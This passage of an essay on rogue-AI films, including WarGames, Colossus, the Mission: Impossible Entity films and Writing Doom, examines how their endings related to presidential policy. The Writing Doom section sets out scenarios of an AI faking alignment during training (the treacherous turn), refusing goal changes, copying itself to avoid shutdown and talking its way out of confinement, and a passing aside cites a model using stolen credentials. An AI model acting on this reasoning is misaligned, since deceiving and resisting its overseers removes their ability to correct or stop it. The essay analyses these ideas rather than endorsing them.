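The words Kaplan quotes don't show which part of the plot Reagan was asking about. Kaplan follows them with a sentence of his own, outside the quotation marks, asking whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) puts that sentence inside the quotation marks, which makes Reagan appear to ask specifically about hackers. He may have meant that, but Weinberg took Nancy Reagan's nearly identical question to be about a computer malfunction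 that almost starts a nuclear war, and her husband could easily have meant the same.

Whatever Reagan meant, the Pentagon treated his question as one about hacking. Vessey took it to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how to break into other people's systems. An official responsible for the missile crews might have given Reagan a different answer.

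### Break-in or automated launch?

NSDD-145 addresses the kind of break-in shown in *WarGames*. The published text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warns that these systems are "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and other exploitation by foreign powers, terrorists and criminals. It sets up a steering group of senior officials with a committee beneath it, and assigns the NSA director to review standards and check government systems for weaknesses. It contains nothing about nuclear launch, or about which decisions people should not leave to a computer.

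The government deleted one passage from the public version of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, which leaves a little doubt about what the full policy says. In a draft, the paragraph whose number is missing from the public version concerns foreign buyers and renters of property who might threaten American communications. The final version is unlikely to have replaced this with a rule about missile silos.

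David Scott Lewis, the hacker who was the writers' main model for David, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, the Americans and the Russians took more of their systems offline and new provisions put more humans in the loop. Lasker and Hartinger wanted such changes, but nothing in the directive supports Lewis's claim, and he didn't name any other order that would.

Congress also focused on hackers. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking in 1984, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *AMMC #2*, an issue of a film newsletter, says that Congress and the press found the AI part of the story far-fetched. It quotes NBC telling viewers that nobody could really play the game with NORAD, "which means the rest of us can relax and enjoy the film".

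I don't know of any evidence that the ending steered them, though one could argue that it did. WOPR learns that nuclear war can't be won, so the film seems to resolve the danger of automated launch, but it leaves the open phone line unfixed. There is also a more mundane explanation.

Officials could write a law against breaking into a computer, and teenagers reportedly inspired by *WarGames* were soon caught inside systems at places like the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

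### How much did the film cause?

An officer's note in the CIA's files, written on September 7, 1983, complicates the story. The officer attached an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, twelve weeks after the screening, and the NSA supplied a draft. The note doesn't mention the film or Reagan's question.

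The timing fits Kaplan's account, and so does the officer's warning that the new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, a considerable change from the old directive's scope. A president asking about computers could have prompted that change. But the NSA also stood to gain from it, and Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that NSA people essentially wrote the directive, giving their own agency power over standards for every computer in the country. The film probably brought the subject presidential attention, but it is much harder to credit the film with the directive's contents.

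Weinberg has denied that films changed Reagan's policies at all, but he was talking about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. A 2018 opinion piece in The Washington Times similarly argues that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. Neither claim covers computer security, on which Reagan had no well-known prior convictions.

The best argument for the importance of WarGames is that a direct warning had already failed. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had explained in 1967 why networks would be insecure, but the team building the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, asked not to be burdened with the problem. Years later, Lasker and Parkes asked Ware whether an outsider could reach NORAD's computer by phone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. Lasker and Parkes put his warning into the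 script, and it reached the president through the film.

The directive didn't hold attention for long. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it a positive step, and the bodies working under it were still issuing rules a year later, including the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). But Congress objected to the NSA's new powers and passed a bill removing them. By the time intruders got into military networks in the 1990s, Kaplan writes, senior officials had forgotten the directive or had never heard of it.

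### Biden and an AI still at large

The Entity, the AI in *Dead Reckoning Part One*, sinks a Russian submarine by showing the crew an enemy that isn't there. It can also imitate a voice well enough to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way during a chase. Its original source code is in the wreck, and governments compete for the two halves of a key that gives access to it, because each hopes to control the Entity. Hunt wants to destroy it. By the end he has the whole key, but he hasn't reached the code in the sunken submarine, and the Entity is as powerful as ever.

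Biden watched the Mission: Impossible film at Camp David some time between its release in July 2023 and October 30, when he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and made a modest claim about its effect to the Associated Press: "If he hadn't already been concerned" about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Hagy and Jones (2023) went further in a Fortune article, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, writing that the film "helped inspire" the order.

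Their own article gives reasons to doubt that the film did much. The order had been months in the making. Reed said that Biden was already "impressed and alarmed" by AI, having seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The administration had also published an outline for an AI bill of rights, met the heads of the leading companies and obtained voluntary safety commitments from them. The film opened in July, so it can't have prompted the earlier work. It might have made Biden more impatient, but Reed didn't say that it did.

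The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and dealt with privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content. One passage comes close to the film, which is where the order lists evading human control through deception among the abilities that could make a model dangerous. Researchers had already worried about this for years, so the idea need not have come from the film.

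Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted a little less than fifteen months.

### The plan that traps the Entity

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* opened four months after the revocation. In it, the Entity is taking over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one and intends to start a war. The war would destroy the computers it runs on, so it plans to take refuge first in a South African vault that can preserve digital records through a catastrophe.

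Hunt's team turns this need into a trap. Hunt dives to the submarine and recovers the module with the source code. His friend Luther Stickell has written malware, the "poison pill", to combine with it. When Hunt joins the two, the Entity has to retreat into a single drive in the vault, and Grace, a thief who now works with Hunt, pulls the drive out just before the Entity can escape. Meanwhile the American president is under pressure to destroy the other nuclear powers before the Entity can use their missiles, but refuses. As in *WarGames*, the world survives partly because someone in authority decides not to fire.

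The drive is the kind of physical target that Boyd complained about, but *The Final Reckoning* at least explains why a machine that is everywhere would be in one place. Software usually moves by copying itself, though, which leaves the original where it was. The plan succeeds only if nothing of the Entity remains outside the drive, and viewers have to trust that the poison pill ensures this.

In the last scene, in London, Grace gives Hunt the drive and he walks away with it. He doesn't hand it to a government because, in the previous film, he saw every government that learned of the Entity, including his own, try to own it. The sequel adds a more personal reason. The Entity grew from the Rabbit's Foot, a mysterious object Hunt stole in *Mission: Impossible III* (2006), so he has already seen what other people made of something he retrieved.

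The Entity is contained but still exists, so more of the threat remains than after most victories. Keeping it contained depends on Hunt, who could lose the drive and will eventually die. Smashing the drive would solve that problem but leave a larger one, because the governments that competed for the Entity have agreed to nothing and could pay someone to build another. The ending relies on one man's good character, which may suit a series about Ethan Hunt but isn't a policy anyone could adopt.

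Reviewers paid more attention to the stunts, the length and the heavy exposition than to the fate of the drive, and much of the discussion of the ending was about whether Tom Cruise was done with the series. CinemaScore, which polls opening-night audiences, recorded an A for *Dead Reckoning Part One* and an A-minus for *The Final Reckoning*. Viewers evidently didn't much mind that the first film ended with the AI still at large. But the grades cover the whole film, so they can't show whether anyone left the second one thinking the danger was over.

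### Did either president respond to the ending?

The films' endings apparently didn't shape either president's reaction. Weinberg and Kaplan both describe Reagan or his wife asking whether the danger in *WarGames* was real, but neither reports Reagan saying anything about the tic-tac-toe game or the computer calling off the attack. Reed described Biden worrying about what could go wrong, but Biden couldn't have known how the story ended because *The Final Reckoning* hadn't come out yet.

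Reagan's case is more interesting because he should have been easy to reassure. *The Child Monarch*, Hertzberg's review of Lou Cannon's Reagan biography, describes a man who "believes fervently in happy endings" and who couldn't stop talking about *WarGames*. The film ends happily, but he still asked his top general whether its plot could happen. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about victory endings, that viewers who see the machine stop lose interest in the problem.

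Reagan's question doesn't count against a subtler version of the claim. He asked whether the danger was real, not whether people would overcome it. He may have been quite confident that they would. Less than three months earlier, he had called on scientists to invent a defense against nuclear missiles, so he was hardly a pessimist about technical solutions. No one seems to have recorded how likely he thought people were to overcome the danger, before or after he saw the film.

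A president who watched a rogue-AI film and did nothing would not make a headline, so these two stories are not a representative sample. By Cannon's count, Reagan saw some 350 feature films at Camp David alone. People remember *WarGames* because a directive followed it, and they remember a few others, such as *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Unlike most viewers, both presidents also had staff already working on the subject.

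David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, has a theory he calls the "WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists who advise on such films want to act like the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, showing people a frightening future along with their power to prevent it. If he is right, a film in which people avert the disaster might prompt more action than one in which they fail, because it gives viewers a reason to try. *WarGames* fits this theory reasonably well. *Dead Reckoning Part One* ends with its AI undefeated, and Biden still signed his order after seeing it, though AI had alarmed him before he saw the film.

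## Colossus and Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die: films in which the machine is not beaten

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), as in *WarGames*, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, stops when it learns that nobody can win a nuclear war, but Colossus rules the world by the end of its film. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), people seem to beat the machine, until one of them notices that it has faked their victory. Neither film ends with a rescue, but people would have to change very different things to be safe from each machine.

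### A computer without an off switch

Charles Forbin designed Colossus so that no enemy could disable it. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a moat of radiation. In the opening scene, Forbin switches it on and gives it permanent control of the missiles, and the president calls it the perfect defense system. The same protections later keep Forbin from disabling it himself.

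Colossus first announces that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a computer called Guardian for the same job, so even if the Americans could switch off Colossus, a second machine would still be running. Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, and both governments agree because the president hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. The computers start with simple multiplication, move on to mathematics that nobody can follow, and then communicate in a way no human can interpret.

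The two governments get nervous and cut the link. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments restore the connection. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. The Americans tell the press that a test went wrong, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

Forbin next arranges a secret meeting in Europe with Kuprin, who designed Guardian. Colossus finds out and forces Soviet agents to kill Kuprin by threatening Moscow. It also puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He claims that a colleague, Cleo Markham, is his mistress and that they need privacy in bed. Colossus believes him, so the two can now plan without being overheard. In most rogue-AI films, this mistake would lead to the machine's defeat.

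Programmers slip a modified test program into routine maintenance, hoping to overload Colossus, but the attempt fails and Colossus has them executed. Meanwhile, technicians secretly replace the triggers in the missiles with fakes. The governments expect this to take three years, but then Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, which gives the technicians an excuse to work much faster. Forbin's group celebrates, but Colossus has been watching the technicians all along. It detonates two missiles, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, killing thousands of people to teach the rest not to interfere.

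Forbin can hide the planning, but somebody still has to touch the computer or its missiles to carry out the plans. Colossus doesn't need an army of robots, because governments that fear its missiles will kill people on its orders. Noessel complained that superintelligences in films are never convincing because the characters keep outthinking them. Forbin's scheme to disarm the missiles is as clever as many that succeed in other films, but Colossus sees through it.

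At the end, Colossus tells the world to choose between peace under its rule and death. It also plans a larger computer complex on Crete, whose 500,000 residents will have to leave. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes its justification: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." Colossus tells Forbin that people will eventually regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love", and Forbin answers, "Never!" Colossus hasn't malfunctioned and shows no sign of malice. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts this emotionless machine with the neurotic HAL.

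*Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide to film computers, lists a design flaw for each machine but no fatal one for Colossus, "one of the few evil computers to have a happy ending". The flaw is Forbin's decision to give up control permanently. If he had kept a way to shut the computer down, there might have been no story. A viewer could therefore take from the film the practical lesson that people should keep an off switch, though the characters learn this too late.

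### Did the ending sink Colossus?

*Colossus* flopped. It cost $2 million to make, and the cinemas that *Variety* tracked took in $308,828. Universal opened it at a single New York cinema in May 1970 as a test, without publicity, and it earned $7,473 in its first week. The studio withdrew it, tried again in Los Angeles in August, and put it on 37 New York screens in October, with disappointing results each time.

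The film's poor box office is weak evidence that audiences won't pay to see a machine win. It opened without advertising and had no major stars, so most of the people who stayed away had probably never heard of it or its ending. Other films without a clean victory have been hits, including *The Terminator* and *M3GAN*.

New York critics liked *Colossus*. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* found it full of humor and intelligence, and recommended it to people who wanted to go to a movie and had "nothing special in mind". Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* thought the script was literate but lacked "an effective ending". TruStory FM's podcast episode *If you obey me, you will survive* disagrees, and argues that viewers in 1970 mistook director Joseph Sargent's cold, flat style for a weakness, when it prepares them for the ending.

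The podcast also connects Colossus to present-day networks that are too large and spread out for a kill switch. The comparison isn't exact, since everybody in the film knows where Colossus is. They can't switch it off because its builders armored it and gave it missiles. But the networked computer was a timely subject. A short online essay about the film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, points out that it reached cinemas only months after the first two ARPANET computers connected.

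Universal apparently didn't mind that the machine won in *Colossus*. No account of the production seems to mention a different ending, and the studio's known demands were about other things. An executive insisted that the lead actor, Hans Gudegast, take a less German name (he became Eric Braeden), and the studio changed the title because it feared people would expect a film about Hercules. In May 1970, *Variety* gave the ending away in a headline, "Computer-as-Dictator Beats Sabotage", and noted that Universal was selling the film as "science-fact".

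The film took its ending from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, adapted for the screen by James Bridges, in which Colossus also takes over. Jones reversed that victory in a sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), which ends with the computer immobilized and Martians arriving on Earth. In a third book, the Martians explain that they wanted Colossus out of the way because they intend to take half of Earth's oxygen, which will kill nearly a quarter of humanity. Universal filmed neither sequel, so cinema audiences never saw Colossus lose.

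### The 117th attempt

The screenwriter Matthew Robinson finished his first script of *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* nearly a decade before the film's release, after reading Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Matthew Robinson on Writing Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, he told SLUG Magazine that he found the book "so terrifying that it was a comedy". Gore Verbinski directed the film.

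In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, a man walks into a Los Angeles diner and says he has come from a future that AI has ruined. This is his 117th attempt to prevent it. Some combination of the people in the diner can help him, but he doesn't know which, so he recruits a different group each time and travels back when they fail. A few blocks away, a nine-year-old boy is about to complete a superintelligence.

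The man believes that if the boy doesn't build the superintelligence, somebody else will. Cinema Television Music's *Verbinski*, an essay by the critic Billy Stevenson, quotes the man calling superintelligence "an inevitability in all timelines". Rather than try to prevent it, he carries a USB drive with safety code that nobody will write for another fifty years, which he has to install before the machine becomes sentient.

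This plan is more thoughtful than blowing up a laboratory, because removing one builder achieves little. *Terminator 2* avoided that problem by giving Skynet's design a single source. But time travel makes the heroes' task easier here too. Rogue AI is possible partly because nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, and the man has brought the answer from the future. Real builders would have to find it themselves before they needed it.

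His group includes Susan, whose son died in a school shooting, two teachers named Mark and Janet, and Ingrid, who gets nosebleeds near phones and Wi-Fi. They fight past gunmen, teenagers controlled by their phones, and a giant monster made of small animals. The survivors find the boy typing on top of a heap of computers and cables, and discover that he is a clone. According to Bui's interview with Verbinski for Inverse, *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die's Cliffhanger Ending Was Intentional*, the AI was already sentient by then and was using the boy to upgrade itself. If so, the plan was already too late when the group reached the house.

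### A victory supplied by the machine

Cables and robotic toys attack Susan and the man, so Ingrid has to plug in the drive. The AI pulls her into a virtual world and tells her the man is her future son. It offers her a life in virtual reality, which would spare him his terrible childhood. She refuses and inserts the code.

The film then appears to reach a standard victory ending. Mark and Janet turn out to be alive, the teenagers are themselves again, and the man walks out into what may be the first sunrise he has ever seen. But The Cinemaholic's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Ending Explained* points out that Ingrid's nose is still bleeding, so some device nearby must still be active. The man apologizes to her and disappears into the past. When her former boyfriend returns and the monster reappears, Ingrid realizes that she is inside a simulation and that the AI has won this round.

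Stevenson argues that the happiness is the first clue, since real life rarely resolves so neatly. He reads the AI's promise as a world in which every story ends satisfactorily, and says a film that "solved" AI would offer its audience the same thing. This criticism of victory endings is ingenious because it treats the viewer's relief as something the machine can supply. A reading of the film can't show whether viewers felt any relief during those few minutes, or learned to distrust it afterwards.

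The false victory also leaves it unclear whether the safety code works, because Ingrid may have inserted it only in the simulation and not in the real machine. The heroes couldn't check, because the machine they were trying to fix controlled everything they saw. Researchers have a related worry that real AI models may behave well in a safety test because they recognize the test.

Verbinski won't confirm when the simulation starts. Bui asked whether the group was already inside it when the monster appeared, and Verbinski replied, "what's a simulation and what's a timeline?" That leaves viewers unsure whether the battle is simulated, so they can't be entirely sure about the diner in the last scene either.

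In that scene the man is back at Norms, about to start attempt number 118. He sits down with Ingrid, who has never met him, and explains his new idea of using rats to infect the whole world with her allergy, so that nobody can bear to be near the technology. She is baffled, but she begins to smile.

This leaves the ending unresolved, although WhatCulture's *10 Incredibly Bleak Recent Movie Endings*, which ranks the film first, counts it as a win for the AI. The AI does win in the timeline the audience has been following, but the man can still go back and try again.

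### What people want from the machine

Few people in *Colossus* want anything from the computer once it starts giving orders. They obey because it will kill them if they don't, and most would presumably be glad if somebody could switch it off. The human part of the problem is limited to the two governments that wanted such machines.

In Verbinski's film, many people would switch the machine back on. Ingrid's boyfriend shared her dislike of technology until someone sent him a virtual-reality headset. He then chose to live in the virtual world permanently. The students can't look up from their phones. Susan accepts a clone of her dead son that recites advertisements because she can't afford the version without them. In *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse*, a review for the Associated Press, Coyle quotes the man's explanation of how the world ended: "It all started with morning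 phone time."

Verbinski made this appetite central when he and Robinson revised the script. He told /Film that the early draft had some AI antagonists but was very different from the final version. He wanted an AI worse than a killing machine like Skynet, one that demands to be liked because its builders gave it the task of keeping people engaged. In The Austin Chronicle, he admitted that anyone would want an assistant like Radar, the clerk in *M\*A\*S\*H* who anticipates what everyone needs, but he worried that the assistant "is not really going to be yours".

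In the 1970 film, Colossus predicts something like this. It tells Forbin that people will love it and will defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". Forbin answers "Never!", which is easy to believe because the computer has just had his colleagues executed. The people in the 2026 film have much less reason to refuse, because the machine entertains and comforts them before it harms them.

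Destroying the boy's computer would leave people still wanting another one and knowing how to build it. The allergy is aimed at that demand. Like the worldwide blackout at the end of *Transcendence*, it would remove an underlying condition, but it would do enormous harm and people would have no say in it. The man's plan is a joke, but it follows from his belief that people will always choose the machine unless he takes the choice away.

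Rivalry between builders, another underlying condition, matters more in Verbinski's interviews than in his plot. He asked *The Austin Chronicle* whether people are justified in making a harmful thing first because someone else is going to make it. He compared the present approach to driving on a road full of nails and stopping only to change the tires. In the film, though, the builder the heroes have to reach is a child in a suburban house. A rivalry between companies or governments would be much harder to deal with in one night.

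### How people received the 2026 ending

Critics were fairly positive about *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*. Rotten Tomatoes counts 81 percent of 232 reviews as favorable, and Metacritic gives the film 66 out of 100. Opening-night audiences were less enthusiastic and gave it a B on CinemaScore, compared with an A-minus for *The Final Reckoning*. The film earned about $10 million worldwide on a budget of $20 million.

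The ending may have contributed to the film's B grade and poor ticket sales, but so may its 134-minute length and its jokes about school shootings, and a single grade can't separate their effects. The trailer promised a romp and may have attracted people who then felt cheated, as WhatCulture's complaint suggests. Coyle thought the film became more wayward as it went on and that its setup was better than its follow-through, a problem he saw in most science fiction. Other reviewers complained about heavy exposition and dated satire.

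Every major studio declined to acquire the film, according to /Film, before the small distributor Briarcliff took it. Robinson told Script Magazine, in *Rage, Rockwell, and Why Subtlety Was Never the Point*, that studios had repeatedly offered to buy the script if he cut the school shootings, but he didn't mention anyone asking for a happier ending.

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the ending of *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*. An online essay, *'Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die's Ending is Actually Perfect* (2026), praises it for showing that people will protect their humanity by "learning to coexist with what cannot be stopped". According to the BFI's review, the film expresses fury at the public's passivity and presents the dominance of generative AI as "far from a foregone conclusion". WhatCulture saw the ending as a predictable victory for the machine.

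The BFI's reading fits the plot better than the essay's. The man believes that superintelligence is inevitable, but he doesn't believe that it has to win, or he would stay in the future. He also plans to make the entire world allergic to Wi-Fi, so he hasn't learned to coexist with the technology. Still, the essay shows that a viewer can conclude that resistance is useless even after watching the man refuse to give up for the 118th time.

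### Resignation, a sequel, or a call to act?

That essay illustrates one objection to open endings. If the heroes do everything right and still lose, viewers may decide that nothing can be done about the real problem either. Kirby's "WarGames Effect" supports this objection, since it depends on showing people that they can prevent the disaster. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* shows determined people with very little power. Three writers can't establish how often viewers react with resignation. Experiments that give different people different endings to the same story provide better evidence.

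Verbinski replies that he left the story open because the work isn't finished. "It's not over," he told Bui. "There's still tasks." He urged people to see the film, go to Norms for pie and conversation, and "join the revolution". He also liked the thought that Ingrid's disease might be the cure, and called forced abstinence "an interesting idea", though hard to put into practice.

This is a rather thin call to action. Verbinski does not say where viewers could join the revolution, and the only specific measure he discusses is an imaginary illness. He told *The Austin Chronicle* that AI is coming, "so at some point fear isn't going to help and you have to engage", but engaging could mean campaigning against the technology or getting used to it.

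Some of his other remarks sound closer to resignation. He told Giroux (2026), in *Director Gore Verbinski Embraces the Absurdity of Life*, that people will have to surf the AI tsunami because "We don't have another choice." The metaphor suggests that people can adapt to AI well or badly but can't stop it. In Bui's *Gore Verbinski's Apocalyptic Warning Against AI*, he called the film a cautionary tale with "a little medicine in the cake" and a good choice for a date. He was promoting a film in all these interviews, so no single one is a reliable guide to his settled view.

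He also gave Giroux an artistic reason for leaving the ending open. He admires the Japanese animated film *Akira* because he is still trying to work out its last twenty minutes and keeps going back to it. "You don't want to answer every question, so there's more," he said. A filmmaker can leave an ending open for this reason without meaning to urge anyone to act on AI. When Script Magazine asked Robinson what he hoped would stay with audiences, and suggested the warning as one possibility, he said he hoped they would remember how much they love original science fiction and seeing films in theaters.

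The other objection is that an open ending merely advertises a sequel, and a time loop could supply any number of them. The film lost money, which makes a sequel unlikely, though we can't infer from that what its makers hoped for when they wrote it. Verbinski seems to have been more interested in people seeing this film again, since he told Giroux that its hidden numbers and triangles were reasons to watch it more than once. He said he hoped to adapt George R. R. Martin's short story "Sandkings" next.

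## Writing Doom: screenwriters look for a way to beat a superintelligence

*Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film by the UK filmmaker Suzy Shepherd, takes many of its ideas from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which also prompted Robinson to write *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*. Five television writers sit around a table planning the sixth season of a political drama about British intelligence. The network's executives have told them the villain must be an artificial superintelligence. One writer objects that it would be too easy to defeat, and another that it would be impossible to defeat.

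The second is Max, a machine-learning PhD student who got into the writers' room by writing popular fan fiction about the show. Jerry, the head writer, doubts most of what Max tells him. Three others sit between them: Gail, a technology consultant; Anders, who studied international relations; and Mimi, the youngest.

### Choosing a goal and watching for trouble

The writers first look for a goal that would keep the machine harmless. They consider winning at chess, but a clever enough chess program, like the machine in Bostrom's mathematical example, would always try to get more computing power, and it might take the electricity from hospitals to do so. A machine told to cure cancer might seize every computer to test drugs. One told to increase happiness, defined as dopamine, might keep a trillion rats in cages on heroin.

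Somebody points out that a machine that smart would know what people had meant. Gail answers that people know sex evolved to be pleasant because it leads to babies, but they invented condoms anyway. A machine could likewise understand its designers' purpose without sharing it.

The next proposal is to watch the machine and turn it off when it starts stealing electricity. Max replies that it could pretend to be on our side. Developers train a model partly by rewarding behavior they like. Suppose one machine has the goals its developers intended, and a second has different goals but can predict that they would alter or delete it if they found out. Both have a reason to behave well during training, so both earn high rewards, and the developers can't tell from the rewards which machine they have. The second machine keeps behaving well until people can no longer stop it. Researchers call the change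 in behavior that follows the treacherous turn.

Max compares the developers to a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can test candidates, but every dishonest one knows the child is watching. The child may even prefer a crook who says ice cream for dinner is great for your teeth to an honest adult who forbids it. When one of the others suggests trying different machines until one works, Max says people will get only one chance once they depend on AI for everything.

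The remaining option is to lock the machine in an underground computer with no internet connection. Max thinks it would talk its way out, as Einstein eventually would if Neanderthals held him prisoner. Gail doubts that anyone would lock it up, because companies want AI to do important work and are already connecting it to the internet. Her answer has held up better than his, since the OpenAI model behind "Skynet Day" relied on stolen credentials and didn't need superhuman persuasion.

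### Why not just turn it off?

Jerry now starts a game the writers use to find plots. One team proposes moves for the heroes, and the other responds with the villain's. He puts people on the side they don't believe in so everyone has to think.

The heroes begin by asking the machine to let them change its goal, and it refuses. Gail explains that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because taking it would work against everything he already wanted. Another writer points out that our ear for harmony may have evolved to pick out running water or birdsong, but nobody would give up guitar solos for that reason. The machine might see destroying humanity the way we see cutting down a tree to make a guitar.

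Then the heroes try to change the machine's code by force. Gail, playing the machine, says she is smarter than they are and will copy herself onto a million hard drives. She also asks what they would change her code to, since they can't say what human values are.

The heroes could cut the power, but to do this in time they would have to know that something is wrong, and a machine that behaves well until it is strong gives them no warning. One of the writers objects that machines have no survival instinct, but almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. A chess program, for example, can't win games while it is off. If the machine has already copied itself to other computers, switching off one leaves the copies running.

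The writers on the heroes' side then propose shutting off the whole world's electricity. The writers on the other side ask how the heroes would persuade everyone on Earth to switch off at the same moment to defeat an enemy nobody can see. By then, the machine might control the grid, or it might have killed everyone because that was easier.

Shepherd found this exchange hard to write. In the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), a podcast interview, she recalled giving a character the line about turning the AI off and then thinking that maybe we could. She had read *Superintelligence* in 2018 and believed she understood the subject, but she had to study it again.

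Gail's hard drives are a weak point in the argument. A copy on a drive does nothing until a person or the machine loads it onto a computer that can run it. The largest AI models need racks of specialized chips, and people might be able to watch the places that have them. The machine would do better to stay in the data centers where it already works and make itself too useful to unplug, which is what Max expects.

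### Losing to Stockfish

When someone demands to know how the machine would kill everyone, Max admits that he has no idea. He also doesn't know what moves Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will play against him, but he knows that it will beat him.

Max can predict that he would lose to Stockfish without predicting its moves, because he only has to know how much stronger it is. To predict its moves, he would have to find the best move in each position as well as Stockfish does, and then he wouldn't lose. Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that she took the comparison from a TED talk, probably Yudkowsky's.

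The comparison with chess is limited. Stockfish has a long record of beating people from equal starting positions, but no superintelligence has a record against humanity, and the two sides might not start equal. Stockfish would lose to a decent club player if it started without its queen and both rooks. A superintelligence would start out owning nothing, while people owned the power stations, data centers and weapons. Max's prediction therefore depends on his earlier argument that the machine would hide its intentions while it improved its position.

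An AI safety researcher had approved Shepherd's first draft, but a second researcher read it about a week before the shoot and told her that she had missed the main point. Without the treacherous turn, he said, the rest was interesting but didn't worry him. She added the speech about the five-year-old and the company, which she admits is a little "shoehorned" in.

### The season they decide to write

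Once the game is lost, one of the writers suggests the usual solution, which is to give the superintelligence an off switch and send the heroes up a tower to throw a MacGuffin (an object that matters only because the plot needs it) into a volcano. They agree that they could write that story, but it isn't what their show is about. Jerry phones the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and do a normal AI story. That change at least meets Noessel's complaint, because the machine will no longer be called a superintelligence.

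Max then suggests setting the season in the present, while there is still time, and making it about preventing a superintelligence, at least until people know what they are doing. The others suggest heroes who try to stop the arms race between builders, pay for research into how these systems work, or negotiate between governments. One of them warns that a ceasefire doesn't always calm a conflict, and another answers that it gives people more time. The film ends as they start working on the idea.

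The screenwriters' new plot deals with the underlying conditions that most victory endings ignore. It also solves their problem as writers, because the opponents are now companies and governments, which heroes can persuade, outvote or embarrass. *Writing Doom* ends before anyone works out whether the heroes succeed.

### Why a script gives the machine a weakness

Max blames screenwriting for everyone's confidence that people would win. He says Western story arcs train audiences to believe that every fight is "overcomable". A writer's job is to invent an enemy that the heroes can beat with some struggle: "Not too much, not too little, just enough for a season." In real life, people sometimes just lose. If he is right, these story arcs are one source of Bostrom's good-story bias.

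The game shows what happens to a plot when the enemy can't be beaten. The heroes propose a plan, the machine blocks it, and the next scene repeats the pattern. To move the story forward, the writer has to give the machine something it can't do or hasn't noticed. The Entity needs one particular vault, Ultron loses his access to the internet, and Skynet's design depends on one chip. The writers mention the film *Antz*, which made its ants as intelligent as people so that they could have a story.

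A story can give its heroes a chance of winning and still have them lose. In *Colossus*, Forbin has a clever plan, and the machine beats him. When heroes do win, other pressures are probably more responsible. Executives wanted the first *Terminator* to end with an embrace, and a television series usually needs its heroes alive for the next season. Viewers may also like to see the right side win. Shepherd's impression is that "people want the world to work in stories" and want to have heroes.

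Some people in the film business seem to want this in real life too. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira interviewed two Hollywood producers who had lost their jobs early in the AI boom. Sophie expected AI to kill people but not to wipe out humanity, and imagined the survivors banding together to fight back. She added, "if we go down, I want a dramatic ending". She was at least partly joking, but the future she expected was also dramatic.

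*Transcendence* (2014) shows how far a script may have to go to let humans win. When the AI researcher Will Caster is dying, his wife, Evelyn, and a friend upload his mind to a computer. Within a few years he has already won by the rules of Jerry's game, because he has built a vast underground laboratory, can heal the sick and control those he heals, and is spreading microscopic machines through the air and water.

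The friend writes a virus that can destroy Will, and Evelyn agrees to carry it in her body and ask Will to upload her. Will sees at once what she is doing. Soldiers then shell the site, fatally wounding Evelyn and leaving Will too little power to both heal her and upload the virus. The people holding their friend captive threaten to kill him unless Will uploads it. Evelyn asks Will to save their friend, so Will uploads the virus, which kills Will and causes the worldwide blackout.

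The plan works only because the machine sees through it and lets it work. Will still loves Evelyn, and the plot depends on that weakness. A machine that cared only about chess would have repaired its power supply first. The ending makes sense as a love story, but it is an odd victory over a dangerous AI. People can win only if the AI cares what they want, and if it does, they may not have needed to destroy it.

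### The skeptic who isn't in the room

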